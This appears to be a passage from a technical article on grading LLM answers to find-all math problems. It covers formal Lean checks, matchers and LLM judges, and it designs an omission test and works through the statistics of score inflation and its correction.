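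No such proof exists for {3} as the answer to the find-all quadratic, so Lean cannot accept it.

*Beyond Theorem Proving* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2025) splits the proof for find-all problems into two directions. The forward proof derives the answer from the conditions, which shows that the answer covers every solution. The backward proof shows that everything in the answer meets the conditions. Someone who answers only "x = 3" to the quadratic can't complete the forward proof, because x = −2 also satisfies the equation.

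The backward direction is still necessary if the answer must contain no extra values. For √(x + 6) = x, working forward by squaring both sides gives "x = 3 or x = −2", which includes every solution but also the invalid −2.

A valid proof can support a useless answer. For the quadratic, someone could propose "the set of all real y with y² − y − 6 = 0". The formal statement is then trivially true because the answer only repeats the question. Sun and colleagues show this with a competition problem that asks for the smallest possible length of a triangle's side. The correct answer is 245, but Lean also accepted a proof whose answer was, in effect, "the smallest possible length".

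Sun and colleagues exclude such answers by specifying which symbols an answer may contain. For example, an answer that must be a whole number may contain only numerals. Their automatic rules for choosing the symbols covered the correct answers to all 75 problems from one collection, but to only 301 of 346 from another. They fixed the remaining 45 by hand because the check would otherwise have rejected correct answers.

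Liu, Zheng and colleagues also use Lean to compare a response with a reference answer. Their method, restricted propositional equivalence, accepts the response if Lean can prove the two answers equivalent using a limited set of automatic proof steps. It can recognise that {x ∈ ℝ | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1} and [0, 1] are the same set, which many text-based matchers fail to do.

Without the limit on proof steps, a prover could use Lean's mathematical library to call two unrelated answers equivalent. *SemantEq* (2026), a paper about comparing formal statements, points out that "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean because the library proves both, so each implies the other. It adds that even a restricted search can sometimes finish a proof from library facts alone.

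A tighter limit creates the opposite risk of rejecting a correct response, because the allowed steps may be too weak to prove that two equivalent answers match. In Liu, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the method's verdicts agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.97). This supports using the method to compare formal answers in general, but the figure is not specific to answers with missing solutions.

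All these checks depend on translating the problem faithfully into Lean. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a way to catch some bad translations. If a problem has only one correct answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation must be wrong. This test does not work for "Find a real root", where Lean should accept both 3 and −2.

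It could work for find-all problems if the answer is the whole set. Only one set can contain exactly the values that meet the conditions, so proofs for two different sets would reveal a contradiction in the formal statement. But a translation that leaves out a condition can still have exactly one answer, which would be wrong. If the translation of "Find the positive x with x² − x − 6 = 0" drops "positive", Lean will accept only {3, −2}.

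For most benchmarks, translating every problem and response into Lean would take more work than the grading justifies. Lean makes more sense for a few disputed answers, or for proving once that a reference answer is complete.

### Which check to run first

Running the exact check first is usually best, because it takes little compute and, as Huang and colleagues found, seldom accepts a wrong answer. But it rejects many correct answers, so a response that fails it may still be right.

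*Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason not to rely on a matcher alone. It presents cases in which the symbolic comparisons in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, fail on different notations and answer formats. An LLM judge did clearly better. This is a good argument for calling a judge when a matcher cannot parse an answer, but handling more formats does not by itself make the judge better at noticing a missing root.

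Many pipelines therefore accept any answer the matcher passes and send the rest to a judge. This reduces false rejections but doesn't stop the judge from accepting incomplete answers. Suppose a benchmark collects 1,000 responses to find-all problems, of which 600 are complete, 100 are incomplete and 300 contain errors. A matcher that recognises 86% of the complete answers and makes no false acceptances will pass 516. The judge receives the other 484, including all 100 incomplete answers. If it accepts 10 of the incomplete answers, the pipeline makes the same 10 false acceptances as it would without the matcher.

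The fix is to let the program reject some answers for good. When it has read both answers in full as finite sets of exact numbers, and the sets differ, there is nothing left for a judge to interpret. For a find-all problem, this gives the following order:

1. Parse the reference and the whole final answer, including every box.
2. If the sets are equal, accept the response.
3. If both are finite sets of exact numbers and they differ, reject the response. Mark it "incomplete" if it is a non-empty subset of the reference.
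4. If the program cannot parse an answer, or cannot tell whether two expressions are equal, send the response to the judge.

In the example, most of the 100 incomplete answers would probably stop at step 3, depending on how many are plain lists of numbers. However, a parsing error can now cause a false rejection that no judge will correct. Maintainers should therefore inspect a sample of the rejected answers by hand, especially those with several boxes.

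For a find-one problem, the program should substitute the response into the problem's conditions and accept it if they hold. If the conditions are hard to write as code, the judge has to test them.

When the final answer is in ordinary prose, such as "the roots are three and minus two", the judge should first extract the values and write them as a set. The program can then compare that set with the reference answer. The judge can still mistakenly take −2 from the working when the final answer leaves it out, but it no longer decides whether an omission matters.

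A judge can also decide when to use a program. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to call a Python interpreter while grading. It reached 91.9% accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, compared with 88.7% for o3 without tools. Reinforcement learning, which trained the model in when and how to use tools, raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 90.0% on responses where it called one.

The interpreter makes the calculation exact, but the judge still chooses what to calculate. If the judge writes code that tests whether 3 is in the list [3, −2], Python will return `True` even though 3 alone is an incomplete answer to a find-all problem. The code has to compare the full set of submitted solutions with the full reference set.

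## Testing a judge and estimating how far its errors raise the score

No study appears to have measured how often LLM judges given a complete reference accept incomplete answers to find-all math problems. Yin's substitution check passed an answer that omitted a = 0, but that is a single case. The closest results come from other tasks. Petrov and colleagues inspected the 17 solutions, out of 200, on which their checks and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The checks were wrong on 13, with 10 false acceptances and 3 false rejections. Many of the wrongly accepted solutions took a promising approach but did not complete it, which is a gap in the argument rather than a root missing from the final answer. Liu and colleagues tested judges on questions with several sub-problems, and Ren and colleagues deleted facts from answer sets, but neither group removed a root from a list of roots.

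Benchmark maintainers can measure how often their own judge accepts incomplete answers. They need problems with complete reference answers and some edited responses, most of which a program can produce.

### The omission test

An omission test gives the judge a complete answer with one solution removed and records whether the judge still accepts it. A judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs responses that the judge should accept. The table shows a full set of versions for the quadratic x² − x − 6 = 0, with "3, −2" as the reference in every row.

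| Version | What the problem asks for | Final answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | all real roots | 3, −2 | correct |
| One solution removed | all real roots | 3 | incorrect |
| False solution added | all real roots | 3, −2, 5 | incorrect |
| Reordered | all real roots | −2, 3 | correct |
| Rewritten | all real roots | x = (1 ± 5)/2 | correct |
| Find-one control | one real root | 3 | correct |
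| Wrong find-one answer | one real root | 5 | incorrect |

For the find-all rows, most of these verdicts follow published grading rules, such as those in the prompt of Zheng and colleagues.

The second row and the find-one control have the same reference and final answer and differ only in the wording of the problem. A judge that gives "3" the same verdict in both rows is not using the wording. It is too lenient if it accepts both and too strict if it rejects both. The results should therefore include the share of problems on which the judge got both rows right.

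The test takes five steps:

1. Choose find-all problems with at least two solutions and a reference that someone has shown to be complete.
2. For each problem, take a response with a complete and correct final answer, preferably from a model that the benchmark tests.
3. Edit the final answer to make the other versions. Pick the solution to remove at random, since a judge may be more likely to overlook the last item in a list than the first.
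4. Make two copies of the version with a solution removed. In one, the missing solution still appears in the working. In the other, it appears nowhere.
5. Grade each version in a separate call, with the same prompt, settings and parsing code as the real benchmark.

Comparing the two copies from step 4 shows how often the judge gives credit for a root that appears only in the working. Step 5 matters because a checker that does well in isolation can still fail in use. One of Yin's checkers passed all 42 of its unit tests, but in the full system the model it was supposed to check gave it the wrong subproblems, and the checker never received the final answer.

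How each version was made determines the right verdict, so the test does not need a second LLM to label the responses. Yin argues that another model's answer is not an independent standard, because the two models may make the same kinds of mistakes. If a stronger judge labelled the responses and also overlooked missing roots, the test would undercount the first judge's errors.

Edited responses are somewhat artificial. A response that derives both roots and then gives only one contradicts itself, and the judge may notice. A model that really missed a root often argues that no others exist, which could persuade the judge. The test should include some real incomplete answers, reported separately from the edited ones. It should also cover different kinds of omission, such as one root out of eight, a special value of a parameter, or half of an infinite family.

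### How many problems the test needs

Suppose the judge rejects all 100 incomplete answers in a test. Its true acceptance rate could still be above zero. If the rate is a and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no acceptances is (1 − a)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when a is about 3%:

(1 − a)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so a = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The test therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. If a judge accepts none of n incomplete answers, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/n, so ruling out rates above 1% requires about 300 incomplete answers with no acceptances.

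These calculations assume independent trials. Ten edited versions of one problem are not independent, because a judge that misreads the problem once will probably misread it again. Ten repeated calls on the same response are not independent either. Using 100 different problems once each is better than using 10 problems ten times each.

If the judge accepts answers in 40 of 100 trials, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. To compare two prompts, maintainers should run both on the same problems and look at the responses on which the verdict changed. This removes variation caused by some problems being harder to judge than others.

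### From the acceptance rate to the score

Even a high acceptance rate has little effect on a benchmark with few find-all problems. Three numbers determine how many points this error adds to a model's score:

- f, the share of the benchmark's problems that are find-all problems
- u, the share of those problems that the model answers incompletely
- a, the share of those incomplete answers that the judge accepts

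A benchmark with N problems has N × f find-all problems. The model gives incomplete answers to N × f × u of them, and the judge accepts N × f × u × a of those answers. Dividing by N gives the increase in the score:

inflation = f × u × a

The following figures are invented. Suppose 12% of a benchmark's problems are find-all problems, a model answers 25% of those incompletely, and the judge accepts 40% of the incomplete answers. These false acceptances raise the model's score by 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. In a benchmark of 1,000 problems, that means 120 find-all problems, 30 incomplete answers and 12 false acceptances.

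With the same values of f and u, a judge that accepted every incomplete answer would raise the score by 3 points. If a judge accepts none of the 100 incomplete answers in a test, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 3%, which would raise the score by 0.09 points. For this benchmark, that test result is enough to show that the error has little effect on the score.

The value of a should come from real incomplete answers where possible, because the judge may treat edited ones differently. The value of u has to come from the model being scored, since a stronger model may leave out fewer solutions.

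An increase of 1.2 points matters most when two models are close. Suppose, again with invented figures, that model A's true score is 80.0% and model B's is 80.5%. If A answers 25% of the find-all problems incompletely and B about 4%, A's score rises by 1.2 points to 81.2% and B's by 0.2 points to 80.7%.

| Model | True score | Inflation | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
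| B | 80.5 | 0.2 | 80.7 |

The benchmark would rank model A above model B, although B solved more problems. The judge accepted incomplete answers at the same rate for both models, but A gave more of them, so its score rose more.

### When false rejections outweigh false acceptances

The inflation formula covers only one kind of error. A judge also accepts other wrong responses and rejects some right ones, and the observed score reflects all of these errors together. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the combined effect with two rates. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it accepts a right response. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the expected share of responses that the judge accepts is

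p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the right responses that the judge accepts, and the second is the wrong ones.

Model A has a true accuracy of 80%. The judge accepts 6% of its wrong responses, which adds 1.2 points to the score, so q₀ = 0.94. If the judge also rejects 2% of the right responses, then q₁ = 0.98 and the observed score is p = 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.796, or 79.6%. This is slightly below the true accuracy because, out of 1,000 responses, the judge wrongly accepts 12 and wrongly rejects 16.

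Whether the score ends up too high or too low depends on the model's accuracy. The two errors balance when

θ = (1 − q₀) / [(1 − q₀) + (1 − q₁)]

In the example, the balance point is 0.06/0.08, or 75%. Below that accuracy, there are enough wrong responses for false acceptances to outnumber false rejections, so the score is too high. The score is too low above it, where false rejections are more common. Lee and colleagues give an example of a much worse judge, which accepts 30% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones. Its balance point is also 75%, because the balance point depends only on the ratio between the two error rates.

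A judge can wrongly accept incomplete answers and still produce an accurate total score if it rejects an equal number of correct answers for other reasons, such as unfamiliar notation.

### Correcting the score

If the two rates are known, the relation can be solved for the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For model A, this gives (0.796 + 0.94 − 1)/(0.94 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.736/0.92 = 0.80, the true score. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

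Maintainers have to estimate both rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have graded. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the calculation. The estimate of q₁ is the share of correct responses in the sample that the judge accepted, and the estimate of q₀ is the share of incorrect responses that it rejected.

These estimates add uncertainty of their own. With n test responses, m₁ right calibration responses and m₀ wrong ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

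[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator come from the limited number of test responses, the estimate of q₀ and the estimate of q₁. For model A, with 1,000 test responses and 100 calibration responses of each kind, the 95% interval is about ±3.8 points. Even with a perfect judge, the choice of test problems would leave an interval of ±2.5 points. If people graded 200 randomly chosen responses without the judge, the interval would be about ±5.5 points. The judge is therefore still useful here, but the ±3.8-point interval is far wider than the 0.4 points that the correction adds.

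Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test responses, 200 calibration responses and the judge from their example. In 10,000 repetitions at each level of true accuracy, the method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few levels of accuracy.

A general calibration set can't replace an omission test because it contains few incomplete answers. In the example, 15% of model A's wrong responses are incomplete answers, so 100 wrong responses would include only about 15. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the human grading between right and wrong responses to make the interval as narrow as possible. For model A, the rule would assign about 62 of 200 gradings to wrong responses. Only about 9 of those would be incomplete answers, far too few to estimate how often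 the judge accepts them.

### Why one correction does not fit every model

Estimating q₀ and q₁ once and reusing them avoids the work of collecting a calibration set for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the share of right responses differs between the calibration set and the benchmark, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But if the judge is more likely to accept an incomplete answer than other wrong answers, its specificity depends on the mix of mistakes a model makes, so an estimate from one model may not hold for another.

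For example, assume for simplicity that the judge accepts every right response and that the only wrong responses it accepts are incomplete answers. It then accepts 6.0% of model A's wrong responses and about 1.0% of model B's.

| Source of the specificity estimate | Corrected score for A | Corrected score for B |
|---|---|---|
| A's responses | 80.0 | 79.5 |
| B's responses | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Each model's own responses | 80.0 | 80.5 |

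A shared estimate leaves A ahead in both cases. No shared estimate could put the models in the right order if the judge is better than chance, because the correction subtracts the same number from both observed scores and divides both by the same positive number, q₀ + q₁ − 1. This preserves the order and widens the gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. The divisor q₀ + q₁ − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on math and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. These are the differences in accuracy with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, where a positive number means that Gemma did better:

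| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate calibration (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction widened the gap. The 95% interval for the shared correction ran from −49.3 to −19.4, which made the wrong conclusion look certain. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, which matches the corrected figure.

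The math result shows the risk of correcting scores when two models are nearly tied. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. A maintainer could have concluded from this that both models can share the same calibration, but the correction turned a tie into an apparent lead of almost 9 points for Qwen.

The method in the last column, PPI++, starts with one model's accuracy on a sample of responses that people graded. It then adjusts that figure based on how much the judge's average verdict on the full test set differs from its average on the sample. When the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight and the estimate stays close to the human-graded accuracy. In biology, PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overstated its size. It also needs human grades for every model.

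Fiedler's judges were much weaker than a good judge with a reference answer. The judge that Luong and colleagues compared with human graders, for example, had a J of about 0.98. Dividing by 0.98 barely changes a gap, so with such a judge a shared correction would not produce a 33-point error. The correction still could not fix the order of two close models like A and B.

For incomplete answers, checking the judge's acceptances by hand may be easier than correcting the score with estimated error rates. In the invented benchmark, only 120 of the 1,000 problems are find-all problems. A person could review the answers that the judge accepted on those 120 and remove the false acceptances. This takes at most 120 reviews per model, and a program that compares solution sets would reduce the number further.

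Maintainers who publish a corrected score should give readers enough information to assess it. Fiedler recommends naming the method, saying whether the models shared a calibration set, and reporting its size. Maintainers should also report q₀, q₁ and J with confidence intervals, and the difference in J between the models compared. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result. For a benchmark with many find-all problems, maintainers should also report the acceptance rate from an omission test.

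### Two judges on Omni-MATH-2

Ballon and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of how the choice of judge changes scores on olympiad problems. They revised the benchmark of Gao and colleagues and called the result Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read all 4,428 problems twice, and the team edited 647, for example to restore missing information. They set aside another 247 that asked for a proof or an estimate, came with an image, or were unusable. That left 4,181 with exact answers.

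GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 answered these problems. Leading models score around 85% on the benchmark. Two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, graded every answer with similar prompts. Gao and colleagues had trained Omni-Judge on about 17,600 verdicts by GPT-4o. It agreed with GPT-4o on more than 90% of new cases, but with human annotators on only 86% of a sample of 100.

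The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each model's accuracy was when graded by Omni-Judge instead of GPT-5 mini. The four columns group the problems by difficulty.

| Tested model | Easiest | Second | Third | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
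| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |

Omni-Judge gave a lower score than GPT-5 mini in 17 of the 20 cells. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with GPT-5 mini as the judge, but not with Omni-Judge. The gap between the judges also varied by subject. In calculus, Omni-Judge's scores were lower for all five models, by 3.0 to 11.7 points.

The two mathematicians who examined 100 of the judges' disagreements over GPT-5's answers also recorded which judge was wrong. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases, excluding 14 with a faulty problem or reference answer. They sorted the judges' mistakes by cause: failing to assess equivalence, not following instructions, extracting the wrong answer, or no clear reason. Omni-Judge's mistakes came mainly from failing to assess equivalence.

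In one example, the task was to find the smallest possible value of a sum over all orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. The reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5's answer was n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. These are equal. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounds up to 7. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because the expressions looked different, while GPT-5 mini accepted it. In an easier case, Omni-Judge rejected a fraction that differed from the reference only in how far it was simplified.

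The weaker judge therefore lowered most scores, because it failed to recognise many correct answers. It could also have accepted incomplete answers without this showing in the totals. For example, the judges disagreed on 8% of GPT-5's answers, but the accuracy they gave it differed by only about one point. This implies that Omni-Judge accepted roughly 150 answers that GPT-5 mini rejected, and rejected roughly 190 that GPT-5 mini accepted.

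The results also suggest that applying the same correction to every model would fail here. If Omni-Judge's error rates were fixed, the observed score should rise relative to the true score as problems get harder, because there are more wrong answers to accept. It did for GPT-5 and Kimi, but it fell for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, so the error rates probably differed between models.

The audit does not count incomplete answers separately. Its equivalence category includes correct answers that a judge failed to recognise and wrong answers that a judge called equivalent. An accepted answer with a missing root would belong to the second group. The sample also leaves out any incomplete answer that both judges accepted. Ballon and colleagues caution that their results cover two judges with particular prompts and do not show that GPT-5 mini is always right.

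On the problems that had been set aside, both judges were often too strict. For 28 of the problems with missing images, GPT-5 answered that the information needed to solve them was missing, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect. Both judges also marked many good estimates incorrect, including one from GPT-5 that would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's own scoring rule. Errors like these lower scores and could offset false acceptances elsewhere in the same benchmark.

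### A comparison with exact rules

Park and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5, against a program that applies exact matching rules, using the 227 exam problems with integer answers. The models produced 95,072 responses to these problems, and the program found a final answer in 70,431 of them.

The judge and the program disagreed on 483 responses. The judge accepted 351 that the program rejected (0.50% of all responses compared) and rejected 132 that the program accepted (0.19%).

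Most of these disagreements were probably the program's mistakes. The program and the judge disagreed on only 20 of the 44,982 responses that put the answer in a box or contained only the answer. The other 463 disagreements came from responses where the program had to infer which number was the final answer from a phrase or the last line. It typically took an intermediate value from a long derivation, while the judge used the stated answer.

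The 0.50% is also a share of all the responses compared, including the right ones, so it isn't the rate at which the judge accepts wrong responses. If half of the responses were wrong, the judge would have accepted at most about 1% of the wrong ones, even if it was at fault in every disagreement.

This is good evidence that GPT-5 can compare two integers, but little evidence of how well it grades problems with several solutions. If a problem asks for a single number, the judge never has to decide whether "3" is enough when the reference is "3, −2".

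The comparison leaves out the 112 problems with non-integer answers, where a judge is most useful. Even those would be a limited test of completeness, because 77 of the answers are fractions or decimals, which are normally single values. Another 18 are expressions, and 17 are multiple-choice options.
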